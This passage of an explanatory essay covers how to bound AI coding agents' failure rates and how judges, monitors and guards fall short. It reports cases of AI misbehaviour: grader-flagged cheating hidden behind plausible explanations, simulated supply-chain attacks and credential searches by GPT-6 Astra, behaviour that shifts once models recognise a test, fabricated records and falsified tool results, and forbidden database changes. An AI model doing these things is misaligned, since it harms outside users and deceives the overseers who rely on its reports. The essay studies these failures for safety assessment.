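If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and the correlation is 0.2, the effective sample is 3,000 / 6.8, or about 441, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. More repeats of each scenario would hardly help, because 100 scenarios at this correlation are equivalent to at most 500 independent runs, however many times each is repeated. Running 1,000 scenarios three times each uses the same 3,000 runs and gives a bound of 0.14%.

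The company has to assume a value for the correlation here, because runs without failures contain no information about whether failures cluster. It could estimate the value from an older version of the agent that failed more often. The formula is also only approximate for such rare events, so it makes sense to try several values.

Published scores need the same scrutiny. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, 25 scenarios are worth at most 125 independent runs, so even no observed exploits would leave an upper bound of 2.4%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and correlation between runs could not explain a difference that large. Differences of a few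 percentage points between the leading models are much less certain.

Judges also miss failures. If a judge overlooks a fifth of them, it reports only 0.8p, and the bound on the true rate becomes 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%. The corrections multiply:

| Evidence, all without a reported failure (illustrative) | Bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent runs, perfect judge | 0.10% | 10 |
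| The same runs, but the judge misses a fifth of failures | 0.125% | 12 or 13 |
| 100 scenarios run 30 times each, perfect judge | 0.68% | 68 |
| 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the judge misses a fifth | 0.85% | 85 |

The company can measure the judge's miss rate by giving it runs with known failures. If the judge catches 40 out of 50, the best estimate is that it misses a fifth, but the true share could be almost a third. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones. A judge that catches every deleted security check may miss every subtle failure, and then the company can't use the average miss rate to predict how many real failures the judge will miss.

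peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes how convincing a bad run can look. An automatic grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming them, the researcher suspected a fault in the grader, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference changed what the code did. A reviewer who reads only the coding agent's summary could make the same mistake.

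### When the test differs from the job

The bound applies to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose a tenth of the coding agent's real tasks are security bugs, but only 30 of the 3,000 test runs are. Even if none of the 30 fails, those runs alone only show that the failure rate on security bugs is below 9.5%. That would allow 95 failures among the year's 1,000 security bugs, even though the overall test seemed to allow only ten. The company should either test each type of task in the proportion it occurs in real use or state a separate bound for each important type.

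Safeguards can differ as well. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran Astra without its cyber classifiers, which are filters that should block such attacks, to see what it would attempt.

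Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks plant malicious code in programs other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

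These results are evidence of what Astra attempts in such exercises when nothing stops it. They don't show how often the public product would behave this way, since OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour there. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes the same warning about later tests. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

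OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Both conclusions can be right, because a model can behave better across a broad mix of tasks but worse on a particular kind. A company choosing a model for its coding agent would learn more from results on the tasks closest to its own than from either overall ranking.

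An average failure rate is also less informative when someone is trying to cause the failure. A rate of 0.1% is an average over ordinary reports, but an attacker who finds one report that works will send it again. For attacks, it is more useful to state what the testers tried, how much they knew and how long they had. In Gray Swan's tests with 15 kinds of planted instruction, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 93.9% from VERA, where the attacker could adapt over several messages and control more of what the agent read. Nobody knows how much of the difference is due to the models rather than the attackers.

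### Evaluation awareness as measured

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In their tests, training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to real use.

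Newer measurements show that models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test checked whether agents respected warnings they came across during long tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

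Agents' beliefs about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they had noticed a test. Agents that correctly guessed that they should respect the warning did so 61.3% of the time. Agents that thought the test was about resisting planted instructions respected it only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the cases in that comparison matched only roughly.

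Anthropic's models seem to have become more aware of being tested too. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a company document on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated safety audits, and a judge then scored the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audits' other results for this effect.

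In a small experiment by peralice, adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% on a task designed to tempt the model into a shortcut. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

These results rule out a standard correction for evaluation awareness, because awareness lowered misbehaviour in o3 and Fable 5.2, but a wrong guess about the test's purpose raised it in OpenAI's later models. Awareness also makes good scores harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did best in Gray Swan's tests, but the newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. METR had anticipated this problem when it tested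 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour, and said that much cleaner results from future models might be a reason for more concern.

If the coding agent recognised 1,800 of the 3,000 runs as tests, only 1,200 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and the bound rises to 0.25%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the agent may have recognised other runs as tests without writing it down.

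### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build the test from real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation", in which a new model continues real, anonymised conversations, among its methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits by agents that search for failures. The tasks then match the mix found in real use and lack the artificial wording of exam questions. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that a model may still recognise the test. If a simulated tool gives an answer inconsistent with the rest of the record, the model may notice, and each generation of models is better at this.

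The company can avoid simulated tools for most of its agent's work. It can restore the repository to its state on the day a bug report arrived and let the agent run real commands in the usual virtual machine. Only the function that opens pull requests needs to be replaced, with a stand-in that stores the proposal instead of sending it. If the repository is public, the model may have seen the eventual fix during training, so recent reports are better than old ones. The restored copy also mustn't contain later changes that reveal the answer.

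Past reports can't include attacks that nobody had tried or features that didn't exist. The company can cover part of this gap by running a new version of the agent on incoming reports for a few weeks while the old version still does the actual work. It can also compare failure rates in tests and in use, as OpenAI has begun to do. If the agent does much better or worse on the job than in the tests, the tests aren't measuring how well it does the job.

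Rare disasters seldom appear in real usage, so testers still have to look for them deliberately. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and fabricating records without telling the user. AISI based its Astra scenarios on earlier incidents, but it regards finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

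### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A clean run on a bug report doesn't show whether the report had no chance of making the agent do harm or, say, a 2% chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each input is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call the input's elicitation probability. The chance of meeting an especially dangerous input grows with the number of inputs, and they found that this growth follows a pattern.

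The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory predicts that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores will follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The score of the worst input among n then rises linearly with log n, so it can be extrapolated to more inputs than were tested.

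For the coding agent, suppose the most dangerous report in 100 has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 5% chance. On a straight line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Here it falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65, so at 10,000 reports it should be about 1.95, which gives the worst report of the year about a 14% chance of causing harm. A test that ran each of the 1,000 reports once could easily have found nothing.

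Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several older Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but a count of zero failures would have given no forecast.

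The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, and that the pattern among rare inputs continues among the rarest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and didn't study attackers who adapt. A separate danger, such as one unusual phrase that always triggers misbehaviour, wouldn't show up in the ten highest scores unless the test inputs included it.

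The number of runs required is another obstacle to testing agents. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes one step. Harm by an agent usually emerges over a long run, so the company would have to repeat whole runs. Measuring 1,000 reports 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, ten times the agent's yearly workload. The company could reduce that number by dropping reports that show no sign of trouble after a few runs and concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

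### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this limit for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft software may need a failure rate below one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also considered combining several separately written programs, so that the system could keep working if one failed. The estimated failure rate then depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming this to the required precision would take just as much testing.

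Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if we knew nothing about a system beforehand and it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, 3,000 clean tasks would give the coding agent roughly a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 cleanly, and a 23% chance of completing a full year of 10,000 cleanly. Stronger conclusions require other evidence, but they found that the usual kinds, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, are far too weak to establish extreme reliability.

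To support a claim of at most one failure in a million tasks, the company would need three million clean runs. That is 300 years of the agent's work, and the company will probably replace the model within a year. For that level of assurance against a leaked password, it has to keep the password out of the agent's reach and test that the barrier is in place.

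## Matching evidence to claims and recording what remains unchecked

The company now has several results for its coding agent. A guard refuses merges without approval, 3,000 test runs produced no harmful change, and a monitor that watches runs in progress catches, say, 70% of failures. These results have no common unit, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless. The guard covers one action in every run, while the tests cover many kinds of harm in only 3,000 runs. The 70% measures how well the monitor detects failures, not how often the agent fails.

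Results that look alike can measure different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared ways of judging the same 2,160 episodes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the outcome with an answer key. Companies without an answer key often ask a language model to judge the transcript instead. When the model judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of episodes.

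Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy. The model judging the episodes passed all 11. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The comparison favours the program, because the 11 cases included only changes that the task did not call for. But it shows that a judge can be very consistent and still miss a whole class of failure.

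An average would hide such failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes. In 27–78% of them, the agent had broken a rule, misreported something or ignored what the customer wanted. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-5 graded the runs and was also one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues argue that a good result should not make up for such a violation, so they count a run as a failure if it fails any of six checks. With this change, the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to at most 24%.

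### What a checker can know

Huang sorts such results by the information each checker has. The assessor reads the complete log after the run, sometimes with extra information, such as which fault the testers planted. The agent has only the text it has received and produced before it acts. A guard receives that text and the proposed tool call just before the call runs.

What a checker sees limits what it can decide. If two runs look identical to a checker but only one meets the requirement, the checker gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Conversely, if runs that look identical never differ on the requirement, each possible observation has one correct verdict, and a checker that always returns it is never wrong. Let q(run) be what the checker sees and f(run) be whether the requirement holds. A perfect checker exists exactly when, for every pair of runs,

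q(run 1) = q(run 2) implies f(run 1) = f(run 2)

The proof applies however intelligent the checker is, so a stronger model reading the same log is subject to the same limit. The proof doesn't show that anyone can build the checker.

Huang's main example is a phone company's rule that the agent must never restore a line whose contract has ended. The log includes the contents of the customer record, but these may be wrong. An assessor can tell whether the agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended, but not whether the contract had actually ended. A guard can enforce the rule based on what the agent has read by searching the history before each restoration, provided the harness has not dropped the record from that history.

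Suppose the company requires a person to read each of the coding agent's pull requests before approving it. A careful reviewer and one who only leaves the page open for ten minutes can produce the same log. No analysis of that log can show whether the reviewer read the pull request, so the company needs new evidence, such as how many planted harmful pull requests each reviewer rejects.

### Requirements about events and about reasons

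Many requirements concern only the order of recorded events, such as "no restoration after a record of an ended contract". Huang writes these requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. Other requirements concern the agent's reasons. An agent may follow every rule about events and still act on information that a later message had corrected.

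To express this, he adds a second layer that records which statements support an action, which statements contradict them, and which earlier statements they depend on. An action is grounded if the agent's context contains an argument for it and everything the argument rests on still stands. The failure "at some point the agent carries out an action that isn't grounded" then becomes

F ∃a (Exec(a) ∧ ¬grounded(a))

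where F means "at some point in the run" and Exec(a) means that the agent carries out action a. The check depends on an interpreter that turns the text in front of the agent into arguments. If the interpreter misses a correction, the check will treat an outdated fact as good support.

### Claim types and statuses

For each requirement, the ledger names the deployment and the type of claim that would be good enough. Evidence comes in four types:

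| Type of claim | What it states | Example for the coding agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every run meets the requirement, under stated assumptions | The agent's account never merges a change |
| On a named test suite | The requirement came up in at least a set number of listed runs, and none broke it | In 400 test runs that touched a security check, the agent never weakened one silently |
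| Risk bound | For a stated mix of tasks, the chance of a breach is below a limit, with stated confidence | At most one harmful change in 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence |
| Descriptive | A figure about what happened or how well a method worked | The monitor caught 70% of failures |

Each requirement then has one of three statuses. It is established if evidence of the required type exists for the same deployment and the same tests or mix of tasks, and the assumptions have support. It is addressed but not established if one of the company's methods could check it, but the evidence is missing, too weak or negative. It is unaddressed if none of the methods can check it. A requirement that is addressed but not established needs better evidence, while an unaddressed one needs a new method.

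Evidence in the ledger applies only to the deployment it came from, unless a separate argument extends it to another. If a company adds a guard after testing, it creates a new deployment in which the agent sometimes receives a refusal. The old tests don't show what the agent does next. It might explain the refusal to the customer or look for another way to get the same result.

A good record on outcomes also can't stand in for a record on rules. Let V be the event that a run breaks a rule, F the event that the benchmark's judge fails the run, and B the event that the run breaks a rule but the judge passes it. Then

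P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B)

More tests with the same judge give a better estimate of P(F) but reveal nothing about P(B), which somebody has to measure separately.

### The ledger on 456 telephone-support runs

Huang tried the ledger on published τ²-bench runs in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, helped customers of a phone company. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times. Huang extracted 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide and then applied one method after another.

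| Method added | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's judge, which checks the outcome | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker, which reads the whole log | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker, which looks for actions without standing support | 117 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor, which predicts failure during the run | 183 | 407 |

In one run that the judge passed, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and handed the customer over to a human. The judge required only the handover. The rule checker found 30 runs in which the agent restored a line when the rules forbade it, and the judge had passed 22 of them.

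In another run, the agent broke none of the rules, which required it to check the customer's data usage and the price. It read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them a one-gigabyte top-up for two dollars. The support checker flagged the run because the only reason for a top-up would have been running out of data. Most of this checker's other flags were for agents that said a fault was fixed without getting a healthy test result after their last change.

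The monitor's six additional runs are weaker evidence of failure. Huang had trained the monitor to predict when the judge would fail a run, and the judge passed all six, so by that standard they are false alarms. The runs may contain some other fault, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. The total of 407 therefore counts runs that at least one method flagged, some of which may not have gone wrong.

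Huang also replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a guard, which refused every one. The replay added no flagged runs. On a deployment with the guard, the ban on such restorations is established exactly, provided that every restoration goes through the guard and the history is complete. The ban is addressed but not established on the original deployment, because the agent broke it 30 times. Seven of the 20 rules are established on the test suite, and the other 13 had at least one breach. The overall risk of breaking the policy is unaddressed, since none of the methods gives an upper limit on it.

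These methods are simple stand-ins for more elaborate ones, and Huang used them to test the bookkeeping. The failure counts shouldn't be read as typical of current agents.

### What overlap and silence mean

The monitor and the judge both flagged 161 runs. If they had flagged runs independently at the same rates, the expected overlap would have been

456 × (183/456) × (231/456) ≈ 93

A large overlap doesn't by itself show that two methods share a source, since two accurate methods would also agree often. Here the monitor was trained on the judge's verdicts, so it learned to repeat them, including the mistakes. The monitor detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang trained a monitor on that rule's verdicts instead, it caught 22 of the 30, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false. The original monitor's agreement with the judge shows that it can predict the judge, which is useful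 for an early warning, but doesn't confirm that the judge is right.

The rule checker and the judge had no such link. They both flagged 178 runs, close to the 171 expected if they were independent, and the rule checker was the only method to flag another 95. Because the four runs of each task resemble one another, Huang treats the expected numbers as rough references, not statistical tests.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but the agent may still have misbehaved in them, because each method detects only its own kind of failure. For example, the agent never broke the rule "check usage before selling a top-up" in the 181 runs where it applied, yet one of those was the run with the pointless top-up.

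The count of 49 unflagged runs also depends on which rules are included. Huang left out a formatting rule against combining text and a tool call in one message. The agent broke that rule in 452 of the 456 runs, so including it would have left at most four runs unflagged. Learning more about the 49 would require reading them independently or writing a checker for a requirement that none of the methods covers.

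### Capping a claim at its weakest necessary evidence

The ledger treats each requirement separately, but a decision to deploy usually depends on several kinds of evidence at once. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for this situation. They grade the evidence from a test environment on 15 dimensions, such as how completely it records events, how well it contains harm and how closely it matches real use. Each grade is strong, moderate, weak or absent, and evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as absent. For a claim D, the rule is

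L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D)

Here e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions on which any single failure would invalidate the argument for the claim. L(D) is the highest grade the claim may have.

One of their worked cases concerns an agent that does well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing, and ToolSandbox, a collection of simulated tools. Someone concludes that the agent can safely use real accounts. Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for that conclusion on the assumption that the tests included no planted instructions and no irreversible effects:

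| Evidence needed for safe use of real accounts | Grade |
|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the tests | Strong |
| Tests with hostile instructions | Weak |
| Match between simulated and real consequences | Weak |
| Containment of the agent's authority over real accounts | Absent |

The claim is therefore capped at "absent", the lowest grade, however many tasks the agent completes. To raise it, the tester has to examine the permissions on the real accounts. Even then, the claim could rise only to "weak", because two other grades are weak.

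*CAGE-1*, a technical report for companies by Sure (2026), applies a similar idea. It rates agents from 0 to 4 on 12 dimensions and sets a minimum score of 3 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes into production. A score of 3 means that software enforces the control while the agent runs.

### Narrowing the claim or adding a guard

An assessor can raise the cap by claiming less. The claim "The agent completes these tasks with simulated tools" doesn't require evidence of containment on real accounts, so it can be strong if the remaining evidence is strong. But it gives no reason to connect the agent to a real account. Singh and colleagues also require the necessary dimensions to follow from the possible harms and attacks, so an assessor can't drop one because its grade is inconvenient.

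Another way is to change the system, for example by adding a verified guard that stops an agent from spending more than $100 a day from a real account, whatever it proposes. The claim "the agent can't spend more than $100 a day" then depends on whether every payment passes through the guard, whether the guard's running total is correct and whether a refusal actually stops the payment, rather than on how well the agent resists hostile instructions. Singh and colleagues don't give the guard a grade automatically, because it needs evidence of its own. The guard must also be independent of the agent. If it takes the running total from the agent's own summary, the claim depends on the agent's honesty again.

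Im's experiment shows how an untested guard can fail. Without a guard, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes. Im then had a language model check each change before it took effect and, in some settings, send it back for correction or block it. None of the settings reduced forbidden changes by a statistically significant amount. In the episodes Im traced, the checking model rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in. In two of the three settings, a change could go ahead even after the checking model objected, so a reader could have mistaken a log of its objections for evidence of control.

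### How far both methods depend on judgement

Singh and colleagues assigned their grades themselves, using written criteria, and didn't measure whether other assessors would agree. Im's results give reason to doubt that they would. Im's two annotators read the same policy and episodes, met to align their criteria, and then judged again whether the agent had complied. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators were Im and a colleague, so outsiders might have agreed even less. Answering "compliant" every time matched the final human labels about as well as any of the automatic methods did.

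Written rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Huang had a second program written from the same 20 rules, and it agreed with the first on all 9,120 verdicts. This is good evidence that the programs follow the rules, but both rely on the same reading of the company's policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench and found 17 points that a competent agent could read in more than one way. For example, the airline forbids flight changes on its cheapest tickets but lets those customers upgrade their cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. The benchmark's next version permits this in one task and forbids it in another.

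A ledger entry saying that the agent never broke an ambiguous rule is true only under one reading of the rule, so the entry should state that reading. Sometimes the software makes the choice of reading irrelevant. Cao found two ambiguous points in the retail policy, but neither affected a result, because the tools refused any further change to an order once the agent had modified it.

The benchmark's scoring can also omit rules that are clear. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checked 1,368 retail runs for two rules that the scoring doesn't test. In 17 runs the agent looked up products before confirming the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

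Another limitation of the cap, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is not a probability. A claim that needs ten strong pieces of evidence gets the same cap as a claim that needs one, although ten things can go wrong instead of one. By contrast, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that if a method multiplies the probabilities of all the supporting claims, treating each as necessary and independent, every uncertain claim added lowers the total, so a more thorough safety argument can score worse. The cap is better suited to deciding what to examine next than to deciding how much risk remains, and even strong grades throughout don't prove that the evidence is sufficient.

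Both methods also assume that the records are genuine. A falsified record raises the cap only if it hides all the lowest grades, so tampering with evidence that was already strong doesn't raise it. But METR found that agents had falsified some of their recorded tool results in the OpenAI transcripts, so the coding agent's log should be stored where the agent can't write to it.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

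Neither method can check a requirement that is missing from its list. Huang gives the example of an attacker who misleads an agent with true facts. Suppose ten strangers report that the product's login limit has locked out legitimate users. The reports are accurate, but none mentions the password-guessing attacks that the limit prevents. The coding agent raises the limit and says so in its pull request. It has broken no rule about events, and its action has standing support. The missing requirement concerns who supplied the facts and what they left out.

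Huang's logic also describes only one run at a time, so it cannot express requirements that compare several runs. One such requirement is that the agent gives the same answer when only irrelevant details change. Another is that the coding agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test, since a single run shows only one condition. Huang suggests extending the logic to groups of runs.

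People can search for missing requirements before anything goes wrong. Cao found all 17 ambiguous points by reading the policies, before looking at any run, and checked whether each clause covers the situation, settles borderline cases, fits with the other clauses, and relies on anything unstated. Huang mentions tools that extract rules from documents and others that look for unexpected effects when an agent combines skills. None of these methods can show that the list of missing requirements is complete.

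### A ledger for the coding agent

The company can apply both methods in one table. All entries are illustrative and concern the deployment for ordinary bugs unless the first column names the other deployment.

| Claim | Type required | Status | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run discloses the software store's password | Exact | Established, under assumptions | A proxy keeps the password outside the virtual machine; the proxy, hypervisor and host must work |
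| No change reaches production without approval | Exact | Addressed, not established | The account can't merge and the approval rule is on, but nobody has checked the automatic release jobs |
| The agent doesn't weaken a security check without saying so | Test suite | Established on the suite | This came up in 400 of the 3,000 runs; people read all 400 and found no breach |
| At most one harmful change in 1,000 tasks | Risk bound | Addressed, not established | 100 scenarios run 30 times each support only about 7 in 1,000, and they aren't a random sample of real work |
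| Security-bug deployment: no outsider learns of an unpublished vulnerability | Exact | Addressed, not established | Only staff can see the pull requests, but nobody has examined the agent's other outputs |
| The agent reports every vulnerability it notices | Exact | Unaddressed | The log doesn't show what the agent noticed |
| The agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Risk bound | Unaddressed | Nobody can reliably tell which runs it recognised |
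| Requirements nobody has written down | Any | Unaddressed | Someone has to find them first |

The table shows where more work would be useful. An engineer could probably settle the question about release jobs in a morning. Testing the limit of one harmful change in 1,000 tasks requires new scenarios drawn from real bug reports. The claim about reporting vulnerabilities may have to change. The company could instead claim that a separate program forwards every result from its security scanner, which it can confirm from a log.

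Under the weakest-link rule, the table does not yet support the claim that the agent is safe to use on the live repository. In the tests, a stand-in replaced the function that opens pull requests, so the 3,000 runs contain no evidence about what the real account can do. The agent's containment remains unproven until someone inspects that account and the release jobs, and more test runs won't change that.

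The last row should stay in the table permanently. When someone thinks of the misleading reports about the login limit, the company adds a row for that requirement, initially marked "unaddressed". The ledger then looks worse, even though the agent hasn't changed and the company knows more about it. If managers judge the team by the number of open rows, people will have a reason to stop looking for missing requirements.

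## Calculating the chance that several safeguards fail together

The share of harmful changes that get past both the coding agent's scanner and its human reviewer equals the product of their miss rates only if their misses are independent. If, for illustration, the reviewer misses 1% of harmful changes and the scanner misses 5%, the product is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

### What the separate failure rates allow

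Without independence, the two rates only give a range:

max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(pA, pB)

The reviewer and the scanner can't fail together more often than the reviewer fails, so their joint failure rate is at most 0.01. It is 0.01 if the scanner misses everything the reviewer misses, and 0 if the scanner catches all of it. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20 times the product of their individual failure rates.

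Even weak dependence has a large effect when failures are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation, where ρ is the correlation between the two failures:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + ρ × √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call small, raises the joint rate from 0.0005 to about 0.0027.

Dependence between layers matters much less when every layer has to work than when one working layer is enough. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a caregiver robot with three layers that meet their requirements with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The chance that all three do so is 78.7% if they are independent, and at least 77.0% even if they are not. If any one layer were enough to prevent harm, the chance of all three failing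 would be 0.04% if they were independent, but could be as high as 5% if they were not.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two safeguards can fail together even if their builders never met and neither affects the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

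P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult; otherwise the product is too low.

Suppose two safeguards each miss half of the subtlest 1% of harmful changes and catch all the rest. Each safeguard then has a failure rate of 0.005, and the product rule predicts a joint rate of 0.000025. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. The first safeguard misses only subtle changes, so the second has a 50% chance of missing any change that gets past the first. Adding the second safeguard therefore halves the number of failures, rather than reducing it 200-fold as the product rule predicts.

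The formula changes if the safeguards come from different methods, so that different cases are hard for each. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the joint rate as pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB). The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both safeguards. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

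### Programs that different people wrote

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

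Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson had refined the specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused the shared mistakes.

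Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. This time, many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

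Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. So the company has good reason to keep both the scanner and the reviewer, but it can't calculate their joint failure rate from their separate rates.

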